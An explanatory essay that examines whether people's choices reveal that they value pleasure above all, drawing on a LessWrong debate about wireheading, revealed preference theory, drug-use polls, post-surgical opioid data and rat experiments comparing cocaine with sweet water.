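# Do people's choices show that they value pleasure above all? Revealed preference and wireheading

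## What is the dispute over wireheading and revealed preference?

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, in place of the things that normally cause reward, such as food, company or a job well done. People usually associate the word with electrodes, but they also apply it to drugs and, more contentiously, to video games. In economics, a revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what someone chose when the other options were available. For example, someone who chooses tea when coffee is available at the same price reveals a preference for tea.

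Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure and relief from pain. Many people deny this about themselves and say that they also care about their children, or about the truth, regardless of how caring about them feels. If choices are a better guide than words, they may settle who is right. Wireheading seems to test this directly, because it offers pleasure without its usual causes.

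### The 2011 exchange

In June 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and its errors, asked why wireheading would be bad. The contributor found none of the usual objections plausible. People who talked about "valuing" things in the outside world seemed to the contributor to be mistaking their feelings about a predicted state of the world for caring about the state itself. The contributor thought that people simply predict which actions will bring rewards, take those actions, and drop the ones that don't. The post was more a challenge than a recommendation, since the contributor declined to say whether they wanted wireheading for themselves.

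One reader (the critic, from here on) objected that people can be motivated to obtain something without enjoying it, and can enjoy something without being motivated to obtain it. That wireheading would feel wonderful is some evidence that a person would want it, but people can also ask themselves whether they would accept if somebody offered it. The critic considered the question and would refuse.

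The original writer (the proponent) replied that introspection is unreliable. People confabulate, meaning they make up reasons after the fact and sincerely believe them. They also change their answers to thought experiments when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. The proponent's example was the experience machine, a device imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gives people any experiences they like while they lie in a tank. The proponent therefore thought it better to trust revealed preferences, and said that plenty of people already choose crude wireheading, such as heroin, the online role-playing game World of Warcraft, and FarmVille, a farming game that people played on Facebook. The proponent added that more people choose such options as the options improve.

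The critic answered with examples of people choosing otherwise. Plenty of people show no interest in any of this. Others happily play Tetris but won't go near heroin, and some people give their lives for another person. The critic concluded that it was "flat wrong" to call wireheading a revealed preference of humans.

In response, the proponent conceded that the original claim had been too sloppy. No wirehead option is compelling to everyone, and so far only a minority of people prefer any given one.

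The proponent qualified the concession by saying that the options, taken together, are still fairly widespread and that their market share is rising. The proponent had begun with what people want now, but was now suggesting something quite different, about where they are heading.

The two finished closer together than they had started. The proponent asked the critic to consider an ideal maximiser with a goal out in the world, such as an imaginary agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. It would decline wireheading as calmly as it would decline staples, whereas the offer tempts some humans and horrifies others. The critic agreed that pleasure is at least a consideration for humans, and proposed a bounded utility model, in which a good such as pleasure can contribute only up to a maximum, however much of it there is. Somebody like that could enjoy pleasure very much and still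 refuse an endless supply, provided that everything else they care about outweighs the maximum. The proponent accepted the model, but neither of them tried to work out from the examples they had discussed how large the maximum is compared with everything else.

### From the rat's lever to FarmVille

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" date from the early 1950s, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, found that rats would work for an electric current to certain parts of the brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls their 1954 report the original wireheading paper. In the experiments, a wire ran into the reward centre of the rat's brain, and current flowed through it when the rat pushed a bar. An experimenter could count the presses to measure how hard the rat would work for stimulation.

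That measures effort, and it is easy to read more into it. The brain sites Olds and Milner stimulated first became famous as "pleasure centres", but neuroscientists now use the more careful term "reward system". Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, argues that the rats were stimulating a part of the brain that drives an animal to seek things out, and that people had wrongly taken it for a part that produces enjoyment. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, some of the rats pressed the bar until they died of hunger or thirst. An experiment in which the bar delivers only current cannot test what rats do when they have to choose between current and food.

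Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, traces the name to Larry Niven's Known Space stories, which first used it in 1969. By then, Taylor reports, Robert Heath had put electrodes into 26 patients at Tulane University's medical school, between 1950 and 1952. Taylor was interested in whether a mood-lifting implant could one day become a consumer product, which is roughly what the proponent on LessWrong had in mind when speaking of market share.

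The word has since come to cover more than electrical stimulation. LessWrong's reference page *Wireheading* (2023) gives both a narrow sense, applying current to the brain's reward centre, and a wide one, any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling that comes without the things we value. Its examples are cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. Metal Ivy's *A Disciplined Way to Avoid Wireheading* (2025) still uses the wide sense, treating wireheading as an extreme form of something more ordinary.

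Using "wireheading" in the wide sense assumes an answer to the dispute. Anyone who calls a pleasure counterfeit is assuming that people value something besides pleasure, so a hedonist would reject the label. It is safer to reserve "wireheading" for direct stimulation and to call heroin and the other examples "wirehead options", meaning available products or acts that someone says approximate wireheading. Whether games are wirehead options is debatable.

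The proponent meant something more demanding by wireheading than any of this. It covered every rewarding feeling, including bliss, excitement and the feeling of having one's wants met. The proponent's shorthand for it was a vastly improved heroin. This definition answers the common objection that a wirehead could be in ecstasy and still wish for something else, because that person would not yet be fully wireheaded.

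But nobody has ever had that option, so both sides rely on evidence about rather poor substitutes. People who refuse heroin are also refusing addiction, illness and the risk of prison, so their refusal is weak evidence about whether they would refuse a perfected device with none of those drawbacks. FarmVille is a cheap pastime that people can take up while keeping their job, marriage and friends, and it would be strange to infer that they would give up all of those for a better version.

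### Three things a choice might reveal

Even with better stand-ins, the word "reveal" would be a problem. People use "revealed preference" for at least three different claims, and much of the wireheading argument's force comes from switching between them.

The weakest claim is that a person's choices are **consistent**, meaning that a single ranking could describe them all. If they are, an economist can give each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options, and call the numbers utilities. These numbers summarise the choices, not the reasons for them, so a heroin user and a nurse in a famine can both be consistent. Utilitarian philosophers use the same word, "utility", for pleasure or for what is good, which makes the meanings easy to confuse. Scott Alexander confused them in *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), an essay on this subject, and conceded the point after a reader objected.

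A stronger claim is that choices are **evidence of what a person prefers**. Alexander illustrates it with a passage by the economist Steven Landsburg, which he quotes from memory. It describes a poll in which two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else. Since all of them were free to leave and none had, Landsburg concludes that the poll showed that two out of three New Yorkers lie to pollsters.

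The joke is partly right, since a person who turns down every chance to leave gives us some reason to doubt their complaints about the city. But staying doesn't prove that they prefer life there, because leaving New York costs money and often means giving up a job and moving away from friends. A New Yorker can honestly prefer life in Vermont to life in New York and still prefer staying to going through the move. What a choice is evidence of depends on the option set, meaning the alternatives open to the chooser at the time, with their drawbacks and risks.

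The strongest claim is that choices show **what a person values**, meaning either what they care about for its own sake or what is good for them. Alexander's example is a man who works long hours, buys an iPhone and has no time for his family. An economist who accepts this claim will say that the man values iPhones more than his family, whatever he tells people. Alexander replies that the man may enjoy his family more but feel a stronger pull towards work and shopping, in which case his choices reflect that pull. Smokers who enjoy their cigarettes only a little but cannot bring themselves to quit are a more familiar example.

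The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) make a related point about welfare. They argue that because people make mistakes, inferring what is good for them from their choices requires further assumptions. With suitable assumptions, they say, an economist can use the same choices to work out both what people prefer and how they sometimes fail to get it. Nobody in the LessWrong exchange supplied such assumptions.

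The proponent needs the strongest of the three claims, that choices reveal what people value for its own sake, to conclude that people value reward in this way and that their talk of other values is confabulation. If heroin users choose consistently, so do many devoted parents, and consistency doesn't show what either group cares about. If a particular user preferred heroin to every other available option one evening, we would know how the user ranked those options that evening, but not why the user wanted heroin. The user might have wanted bliss or relief from withdrawal, either of which would fit psychological hedonism. But the user might instead have wanted to be with friends who were all taking it, which on its face is a desire for company.

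With games the difficulty arises even earlier. World of Warcraft counts as a wirehead option only if its players want the rewarding feeling itself, and would not mind losing the teammates, the contest and the skill if the feeling stayed the same. But the choice to play was meant to prove that players value the feeling in this way. Whether someone sees millions of people wireheading or millions of people playing with their friends therefore depends on what they already believe.

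The critic's examples also infer values from choices. If we cannot infer what a heroin user values from their choice alone, we cannot infer what a rescuer values that way either. But the critic has the easier job, because the proponent proposed the rule that choices show what people really want, and under that rule the rescuer is a counterexample to the claim that people value pleasure above all. A proponent who explains the rescuer's choice by some hidden reward has abandoned that rule and is using a theory about values to interpret the choice.

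### Some people, most people, everyone

The claim "humans want to wirehead" is also ambiguous about who has the preference. It could mean that some people want to, that most people do, or that everyone would if wireheading were good enough.

Nobody disputed that some people want to wirehead. The critic said so before the proponent appealed to revealed preferences, and another reader of the same post reported knowing people who said they would take pure bliss in an instant if it were available. Any argument against wireheading that depends on nobody wanting it therefore fails. But the fact that some people want it gives very little support to psychological hedonism, which is a theory about everyone.

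The critic's examples undermine the claim about most people, which the proponent withdrew. Far fewer than half of people use heroin. The proponent tried to save part of the claim by saying that the options are widespread "in total", but adding heroin users to FarmVille players measures a preference for wireheading only if both groups want the same thing. The claim of a rising market share is also incomplete, because the proponent did not specify a share of what. A growing fraction of people, of hours and of money would be three different findings.

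The claim about everyone is much harder to test because it is conditional. Low heroin use does not count against it, since heroin may not be good enough. A rise in the use of wirehead options would fit the claim, but it would also fit the less interesting hypothesis that some people like these things and they have become cheaper. The proponent seems to have cared most about the claim about everyone, since the observation that more people choose the options as they improve is interesting mainly because everyone might eventually choose them.

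The claim that everyone would choose wireheading is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone would choose it beforehand if they knew what it was like, or that everyone, once wireheaded, would choose to stay that way. Sotala thinks the second would be no evidence of what people want now. Depending on how the procedure alters the brain, it could make a person crave more, not care whether it continues, or even enjoy every minute and want it to stop. Sotala then imagines an "anti-wirehead", whom somebody has rewired to feel excruciating pain and to fight to keep it. The anti-wirehead would always choose to continue, but hardly anyone would conclude that this person had wanted the pain all along.

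This does not refute the version about choosing beforehand. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, defended that version in the discussion under Sotala's post with an example about ice cream. You are choosing between two flavours you have never tasted, and you pick the red one because you like red. A reliable adviser who knows your tastes tells you that you would pick the blue one if you had tried both. Surely you would switch. If so, people who have never experienced wireheading should perhaps be less sure that they do not want it.

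Sotala agreed about the ice cream but denied that the same reasoning applies to wireheading. You switch flavours because you wanted the better taste all along and have now learned which one it is. A person who wants the best life they can have, so long as the enjoyment does not come from wireheading, learns nothing relevant on hearing that wireheading feels even better than they had thought. The main disagreement seems to be whether refusing to wirehead is a prediction about how things will feel or a preference about something other than feelings. If it is a prediction, better information or a better device should eventually persuade everyone who refuses. There is no reason to expect that if it is a preference, and the hedonist's conditional claim is false of anyone who has such a preference.

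## What does a person reveal by playing Tetris and refusing heroin?

The critic on LessWrong pointed to people who happily play Tetris but won't go near heroin. Although heroin is presumably the more intense pleasure, refusing it doesn't prove that they care about anything besides pleasure. Someone who cared only about pleasure might also refuse heroin if they expected it to take away more pleasure later than it gave them now. To see how much we can infer from the refusal, it helps to start with the theory of revealed preference, which is more limited than its name suggests.

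### Samuelson's test of consistency

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. Economists had long explained purchases by utility, which many of them had understood as an amount of satisfaction, but nobody knew how to measure it. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics and derive the same results from observable choices alone. The proponent on LessWrong appealed to revealed preferences to show that people want pleasure, but Samuelson was not trying to find out what people value.

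Samuelson's central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys basket A when they could have afforded a different basket B must not buy B on another occasion when they could have afforded A.

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. They could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for 8 and had 2 left for more fruit, so they seem to prefer the basket with more pears. The next week, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the shopper spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 pears, although 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost 8. By the same reasoning, they prefer the basket with more apples. No single ranking can put each basket above the other, so the shopper has violated the axiom.

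No fixed ranking held by someone who always wants more fruit can explain both purchases. The shopper may still have chosen sensibly. They may have stopped liking pears during the week, or bought the second basket for a neighbour.

The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it can fail to rule out longer cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker fixed this by extending the condition to chains. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the result on which economists now rely most. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the theorem with a full proof. It applies to any finite list of purchases together with the prices at the time. A chosen basket beats every basket that cost no more at those prices, and strictly beats every basket that cost less. If the list contains no cycle in which at least one basket strictly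 beats the next, then there is a utility function that fits every purchase and always rises with more of any good. If the list does contain such a cycle, no such function exists.

Afriat's proof also supplies a way to check. The economist looks for a score u for each purchase, and a positive number λ that converts money into score, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t)

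For the shopper above, each bracket comes to 8 − 10 = −2. The second basket must therefore score at least 2λ less than the first, and the first at least 2λ less than the second, where λ is positive but can differ between weeks. This is impossible, because each basket would have to score lower than the other.

A small change makes the shopper consistent. Suppose they buy 6 apples and 2 pears when apples are cheap, and 2 apples and 6 pears when pears are cheap. Each basket costs 10 when they buy it and would have cost 14 in the other week. They never turned down either basket when they could afford it, so their choices don't conflict. One function that fits both purchases scores each basket by the lower of its costs in the two weeks. Many other functions also fit.

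Passing the test means only that some ranking fits the choices. The score, like any economist's utility number, doesn't show why the shopper made them. The same function would fit whether the shopper enjoys whichever fruit is cheap, gives all of it away, or dislikes fruit and is following a doctor's orders.

Even this modest result needs an assumption about people's preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without one, every possible list of purchases passes the test, because an economist can always say that the shopper was indifferent between everything. The economist therefore has to assume that there is always some slightly different basket the shopper would like better. It is natural to assume that more fruit is better, but strange to assume the same about heroin, since most people would not want a larger dose even as a gift.

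The weak axiom cannot settle the argument about wireheading. Someone who plays Tetris every evening and always declines heroin has never reversed a choice, and neither has a user who never declines a dose. Someone who declined heroin on Monday and accepted it on Tuesday might also be consistent, if circumstances changed in between.

### Options as the chooser sees them

In Samuelson's theory, the baskets are lists of quantities at known prices, and everyone agrees about what is in them. In other situations, people choose based on what they believe their options are, and they can be wrong. In Beck's example, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who inferred that she likes eating wasabi that way would make bad predictions about her next meal. In Hibbard's more drastic example, someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while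 trying to dry his hair, which doesn't show that he preferred to be shot.

Daniel Hausman and other philosophers have used cases like these to object to revealed preference theory. They argue that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing or assuming something about what the chooser believed, so a preference cannot simply be a pattern in someone's choices.

This matters a great deal for heroin, because taking it also means risking death, addiction, arrest, other people's contempt and quite possibly the loss of a marriage. A person's choice depends partly on how large they believe each of these risks to be. Two people who want exactly the same things out of life might therefore choose differently. One refuses heroin because they are convinced that a single dose makes anyone an addict, while the other accepts a dose because they expect a pleasant weekend and think they can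 stop whenever they like.

Tetris is also a package, though a more agreeable one. The player gets some pleasure, along with a problem to solve, a skill that improves and a score to beat. As with World of Warcraft, it matters whether the player would miss the problem, the skill and the score if the pleasure stayed the same. To find out, one would have to offer the player a pill that gave the same pleasure without the game, and see whether they still wanted to play.

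Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who criticised revealed preference theory in papers from 1973 onwards, raised a further difficulty about menus with an example from 1993. An acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the guest would rather stay for tea than go home. But when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, the guest goes home. Adding a third option has reversed the ranking of the other two, which the weak axiom forbids. The guest's choice is still sensible, because they learned something about their host from the offer. Similarly, if someone gives up an evening of Tetris at a friend's flat because heroin appears on the table, their leaving doesn't show that they dislike Tetris.

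Defenders of revealed preference answer both difficulties by describing the options more carefully. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends this reply in detail in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that economists must take some account of mental states when they describe what a person is choosing between, but denies that this forces them to treat preferences themselves as mental states. She proposes two conditions, which Beck sets out: the description of an option should agree with what the chooser believes about it, and it should include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. On this account, neither choice is puzzling, because Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream, and Sen's guest chose between going home and having tea with a host who offers cocaine.

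Beck objects to the condition about features. Some beliefs about an option change what people choose and others don't, and the obvious explanation is that people care about some features and not others. If so, an economist who sorts the features in Thoma's way is using information about motives without calling it that.

The dispute over heroin has the same outcome whoever is right about what economists should mean by "preference". On Thoma's view, we need to know which features of taking heroin mattered to the Tetris player before we can say what option they refused. They might have accepted if the drug had been legal, if it had carried no risk of dependence, or if nobody they loved would ever have minded. We can't tell from their refusal alone. An observer would have to see further choices in which some of these features are missing.

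Other defenders would say that the demand for motives is out of place in economics. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) argues for relying on choice data alone. Its main argument, quoted in the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), is that a new theory based on evidence about the brain or the mind either predicts different choices, and economists can test it with choice data, or predicts the same choices and adds nothing.

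This seems a reasonable rule for an economist who wants to predict what people will buy. But it doesn't help the proponent on LessWrong, who was making a claim about why people choose as they do. Beck mentions a related worry among philosophers. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, then saying that someone refused heroin because they preferred not to take it just means that they refused it because they refused it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a good explanation can work by unifying and need not cite a cause. That defence may work for economists' explanations, but psychological hedonism is a claim about what ultimately moves people, and a theory that doesn't address that can't support it.

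Gul and Pesendorfer's rule is still useful here because it suggests the right question. If hedonists and their opponents disagree about human motives, there ought to be some choice they predict differently.

### Two people who refuse heroin

Beck discusses Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. An observer who saw her only on days without meetings would conclude that she always prefers coffee to tea. That conclusion would fit every choice the observer had seen, but would lead them to predict wrongly that she would drink coffee before the meeting. Choices about heroin pose much the same problem, because we observe them only when the drug comes with its usual drawbacks.

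In a made-up example, Anna is a pure hedonist. Ben likes pleasure as much as she does, but he also cares about his projects and the people close to him, whether or not they bring him pleasure. An evening of Tetris is worth 5 to each of them. Heroin would give either of them 100 units of pleasure now and take away 200 later, through withdrawal, illness and general misery. It would also damage Ben's relationships and work, which he counts as a further loss of 120, on top of any unhappiness it would cause him.

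| | Tetris | Heroin | Harmless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure now | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Pleasure lost later | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Loss of people and projects, which only Ben counts | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Anna's total | 5 | −100 | 100 |
| Ben's total | 5 | −220 | −20 |

Anna and Ben both play Tetris and refuse heroin. Anyone who watched them for years would record the same choices and could fit the same ranking to both. But they respond differently to the harmless drug, which doesn't reduce later pleasure but still takes its users away from their families and work. Anna accepts it at once because it gives her more pleasure than Tetris (100 compared with 5), while Ben would rather play Tetris.

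The example also shows that few kinds of offer would distinguish Anna from Ben. If the drug were improved so that it also left people and projects untouched, Ben would score it at 100 and accept it, as Anna would. Their responses to this drug would be no more useful for telling them apart than their responses to heroin. An observer needs an offer that doesn't reduce the chooser's pleasure on balance but does require giving up something else they might care about.

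Even with the right offer, we learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance. If Ben's loss were 60 instead of 120, the harmless drug would be worth 40 to him and he would take it, even though he would still care about his family for their own sake. He refuses only when the loss is above 95. So a person who accepts may be a hedonist or may just have been offered enough pleasure to outweigh their other concerns, but a person who refuses while fully believing that they are giving up pleasure on balance is not a hedonist.

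A difference in beliefs can look like a difference in values. Suppose the 200 stands for a one-in-five chance of losing 1,000. If Anna came to think the chance was only one in twenty, she would expect to lose 50, heroin would score 50, and she would choose it over Tetris. She would be just as hedonistic as before, but someone who compared the optimistic Anna with the pessimistic one might well conclude that one of them values pleasure more.

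It can also be hard to say which row of the table a loss belongs in. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the thought of another person's suffering makes you miserable and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Imagine a father who refuses heroin because of his daughter. Perhaps he can't face the guilt he would feel, in which case the loss belongs with later pleasure and Anna could reason the same way. Or perhaps he would refuse even if he knew he would never feel guilty, and we can't tell which is true just by watching him refuse.

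Sen took commitment as a reason to doubt that people always choose what they prefer. Hausman would rather define preferences to include everything the person considers relevant, including commitments. As Beck explains, this definition leaves no room for choices that go against preference. It hardly matters here which usage we adopt. If preferences include commitments, a ranking that fits someone's choices reflects all their motives, and we still can't tell from it how much is due to pleasure.

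Hibbard's explanation for staying away from drugs makes the difference between Anna and Ben more precise. Hibbard, a computer scientist, was comparing himself with artificial agents that judge outcomes by a model of the world instead of by a reward signal. He says his picture of the world includes the prediction that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him. He cares about these things now, so he counts that future as bad, even though the future addict might not mind.

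The drug could change Ben so much that he no longer cared about the 120 in the table. He scores the harmless drug at −20 before taking it, but would score it at 100 afterwards. Someone who reasons as Hibbard does decides using their values from before taking the drug. The difference between earlier and later values doesn't matter to Anna, because pleasure counts for her whether or not her other attachments survive.

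That is a coherent way to refuse, and it would apply to a perfected drug as much as to a real one. But it is fairly weak evidence. Hibbard was reporting his own motives by introspection, which the proponent distrusted, and methamphetamine reduces its users' later pleasure so much that Anna would refuse it too.

### If the drugs were legal, or safe

Nobody can offer the public an otherwise harmless drug that wrecks relationships, and trying to would raise ethical problems. Pollsters have instead asked people to imagine that some of a drug's drawbacks were gone. The answers are stated preferences, so they are open to the usual doubts about whether people know or admit what they would do.

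The simplest version of the question changes only the law. *Poll* (Borden, 2007) reports that Zogby asked 1,028 likely American voters whether they would be likely to use hard drugs such as heroin or cocaine if these became legal. Ninety-nine per cent said no and 0.6 per cent, about six people, said yes. *Survey Says…* (Reason, 1990) describes an earlier poll, based on 1,401 anonymous telephone interviews, that had a similar result. Of the respondents who had never used cocaine, fewer than 1 per cent said they would be likely to try it if it were legal, and for marijuana the figure was below 5 per cent.

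Organisations that wanted to reform the drug laws commissioned both polls. Low numbers suited them, and the numbers may well be too low. Borden notes that some of the people who said no may have been too optimistic about their self-discipline, and that actual use was slightly higher than the poll would suggest. In a federal survey the year before, about 1 per cent of people aged 12 and over had used cocaine in the past month, when it was illegal, and legalisation would probably not have deterred many of them. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the poll's margin of error was 3.1 percentage points and likely voters are not typical of drug users. But some respondents may not have wanted to tell a pollster that they would use drugs. Reason's *Do You Like Coke and Smack?* adds that many people who are confident in their own restraint are less confident in their neighbours'.

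Even if everyone answered honestly, the answers would suggest only that something other than the law keeps most people away from heroin. They would not show that people care about anything besides pleasure, since legal heroin would still be addictive and could still kill. Most of Anna's 200 would remain, so she would be among the 99 per cent.

YouGov has asked about something closer to the harmless drug in two polls. In one, it asked Americans whether they would ever take recreational drugs if there were no legal or health risks. Sixty-two per cent said no, 21 per cent said yes and 17 per cent were undecided. In the other, it asked people to assume that drugs had no harmful side effects and that criminal consequences were unlikely. Forty-two per cent of those aged 16 to 34 said they would take drugs, compared with 24 per cent of those over 55.

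The 62 per cent don't want the pleasure even though they have heard that it is safe and legal, which at first seems to count against hedonism. If they had all believed what they heard and had thought that drugs are pleasant, many of them would seem to be like Ben.

There are several reasons for caution in interpreting these answers. "Recreational drugs" covers far more than heroin, and the favourite among those who said yes was marijuana, which falls well short of bliss. A person who expects to find marijuana dull can refuse it on purely hedonistic grounds. People also find it hard to set aside what they know. Someone who lost a brother to an overdose may react to the word "drugs" and say no without imagining a world in which overdoses don't happen. And a drug without legal or health risks may still lead to disapproval at work or arguments at home, which are unpleasant as well as bad in other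 ways.

People's answers also don't match what they do. In YouGov's *Drugs and Alcohol* (2026), a survey of 1,144 American adults, 54 per cent said they had tried marijuana at least once, far more than the 21 per cent who said they would take a recreational drug with no risks. The comparison is rough, because the polls come from different times and used different questions, and some people who tried marijuana didn't care for it. Still, it suggests that people who say no to the imaginary drug are partly expressing an attitude to drugs in general, and that their answer is a poor guide to what they would do if they had the chance.

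The 2026 survey contains a hint about why people refuse. Ninety-four per cent of respondents said they had never tried heroin and would never consider it. The figure was 89 per cent for methamphetamine, 82 per cent for LSD, 74 per cent for magic mushrooms and 39 per cent for marijuana. Most people would rank the drugs by danger in roughly this order. If the refusers mainly objected to getting pleasure from a chemical, the figures would probably vary less. The pattern fits people avoiding harm, which both Anna and Ben would do, but reputation and familiarity vary along with danger and could produce much the same order.

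### Patients who have already had the drug

Nearly everyone who tells a pollster they would refuse heroin is guessing what it feels like. But doctors give opioids, the family of drugs that includes heroin, to large numbers of surgical patients who never sought them out. These patients feel the effects for themselves, with no risk of arrest and little stigma. If the feeling were enough to make almost anyone want more, many of these patients should keep taking opioids after their wounds heal.

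Most patients who are given opioids after surgery stop taking them. *New Persistent Opioid Use After Surgery* (Bologheanu, Bilir and colleagues, 2025) examined 642,857 operations on 559,096 Austrian adults and found new persistent opioid use in 1.7 per cent of cases. An American study of more than 36,000 patients who had not been taking opioids before planned surgery found a rate of about 6 per cent, according to the review *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*. The highest figure in another review, *Reducing New Persistent Opioid Use After Surgery*, is 14.7 per cent.

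The rates differ partly because researchers define persistent opioid use differently. The most common definition is still filling prescriptions between 90 and 180 days after the operation. *The Surgeon's Role in the Opioid Crisis* lists others, such as ten or more prescriptions within a year. The rates also depend on which patients are studied. Gong, Jones and Chan (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors of new persistent opioid use after surgery*, included only patients with no recent opioid exposure before their surgery or injury, because earlier reviews had combined these patients with people who were already taking opioids.

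Time also makes a large difference. The review *Risks and benefits of oral modified‐release compared with oral immediate‐release opioid use* includes a study of nearly 100,000 surgical patients who were new to opioids. Three months after surgery, 4.8 per cent of those sent home with slow-release tablets were still using opioids, compared with 1.3 per cent of those sent home with only the ordinary kind. By six months the figures had fallen to 0.9 and 0.3 per cent. So most of the people whom a researcher would count as persistent users at three months had apparently stopped by six.

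Many people who continue taking opioids after surgery are probably in pain, so it would be a mistake to assume that they have discovered a taste for bliss. Depending on the operation, as many as 85 per cent of patients may develop chronic pain, according to *Reducing New Persistent Opioid Use After Surgery*, and someone who takes a tablet so that they can climb the stairs is not wireheading. In the Austrian study, persistent use was associated with spinal surgery and long hospital stays, which fits this explanation, but also with a history of substance use disorder, which suggests that pain is not the only reason. In the American study, the rate of persistent use was no different after major operations than after minor ones. This also suggests that there are other reasons, since one would expect major surgery to leave more people in pain.

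Not everyone who stops has made a choice against pleasure, either. Some patients stop because their doctor stops prescribing, and if they then buy opioids illegally, those purchases don't appear in prescription records. *The Surgeon's Role in the Opioid Crisis* lists dependence, overdose, hormonal and heart problems, and road accidents among the dangers of long-term use. A patient who has heard about these might give up the tablets for the same reasons as Anna.

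The surgical evidence is more useful against the possibility, raised by Wei Dai's example of the two ice creams, that people refuse a pleasure only because they have never tasted it. Hundreds of thousands of patients have taken an opioid, and the great majority did not keep taking it. This is some evidence against the idea that experiencing a pleasure is enough to make people keep choosing it. It is weak evidence, because a tablet taken on a hospital ward by someone with a fresh wound probably feels more like relief than ecstasy, and the proponent was talking about something vastly better than heroin.

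## What do animals choose when direct reward competes with food or drink?

Some experiments have given laboratory animals an option much closer to wireheading than a tablet on a hospital ward. A rat or mouse can press one lever for a drug, or for direct stimulation of the brain cells that release dopamine, and another lever for something pleasant to eat or drink. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that is central to the reward system.

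These experiments avoid several problems with human choices. The experimenter knows exactly what the options are, and laws and social disapproval don't affect whether an animal chooses cocaine. The animals also try both rewards before choosing, so they know from experience what each is like. The experiments include a second lever, which Olds and Milner's basic set-up lacked.

### Sweet water or cocaine

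The neuroscientist Serge Ahmed and his group in Bordeaux have run many experiments of this kind. In one of the first, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty a choice between two levers. One delivered a dose of cocaine straight into a vein. The other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. Choosing one reward meant going without the other until the next trial.

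Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Among 43 rats with no earlier experience of either reward, the preference was clear by the second day. Cocaine was still rewarding, since rats came to prefer the cocaine lever when the second lever delivered nothing, and they also preferred cocaine to plain water.

The researchers tried three ways to get the rats to choose cocaine. They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They gave 11 rats six hours a day with cocaine for about three weeks, during which the rats more than tripled their daily intake. They let another group take cocaine for an hour immediately before choosing. In every case the rats still preferred sweet water.

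Saccharin supplies sweetness without the nourishment that normally comes with it, so the rats' choice is weak evidence that they prefer natural pleasures to artificial ones. On LessWrong's wide definition of wireheading, which covers any good feeling that comes without the things we value, drinking saccharin water counts about as well as taking cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues found the same preference with real sugar, so the lack of calories wasn't what attracted the rats, but a rat with unlimited food at home has little need of sugar either. The experiment shows that rats can prefer a taste to a drug that acts directly on the brain, but not that they care about anything besides how things feel.

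Cocaine may also have lost partly because it is unpleasant. It activates the brain's stress pathways as well as its reward system, and the inexperienced rats took about 49 seconds to press the cocaine lever when it was the only one available, compared with 6 seconds for the sweet-water lever. A hedonist could easily explain why an animal avoids a drug that frightens it. However, the unpleasantness can't be the whole explanation, because the rats with three weeks of heavy use no longer hesitated much and still chose the sweet water.

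Counting an animal's choices while the effort for each reward stays fixed doesn't show how strong its preference is. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, therefore kept cocaine at two lever presses and kept raising the number required for sweet water. On average, their 11 rats became indifferent when the water required about eight times as many presses as the cocaine. At sixteen times as many, 10 of the 11 had switched to cocaine.

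In another group, the researchers diluted the saccharin to less than a hundredth of its usual strength, and the rats were then indifferent when both rewards took about the same effort to get. So rats prefer sweet water to cocaine only at certain concentrations and levels of effort. An experimenter who wanted to report that most rats prefer cocaine could easily set the effort required for each reward to produce that result.

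Cantin and colleagues also pooled five years of the group's experiments, in which both rewards took the same effort to obtain. Only 16 of 184 rats, or 8.7 per cent, preferred cocaine to saccharin water. The share was slightly higher among rats that had taken more cocaine before the test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even among the heaviest users the share stayed below 15 per cent, though that figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only 13 rats.

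The exceptions seem to have been truly attached to the drug. The researchers took three of the rats that preferred cocaine, restricted their food until they weighed 85 per cent of normal, and replaced the saccharin with sugar. All three still chose cocaine. Eight hungry rats from the same batch that did not prefer cocaine were indifferent between the two rewards when saccharin took about 5.5 times as much work to get as cocaine. With sugar, that figure rose to 10.6. Three animals are too few to support a general conclusion, but their behaviour resembles the stories of rats that starve while pressing a bar, and these rats had food available.

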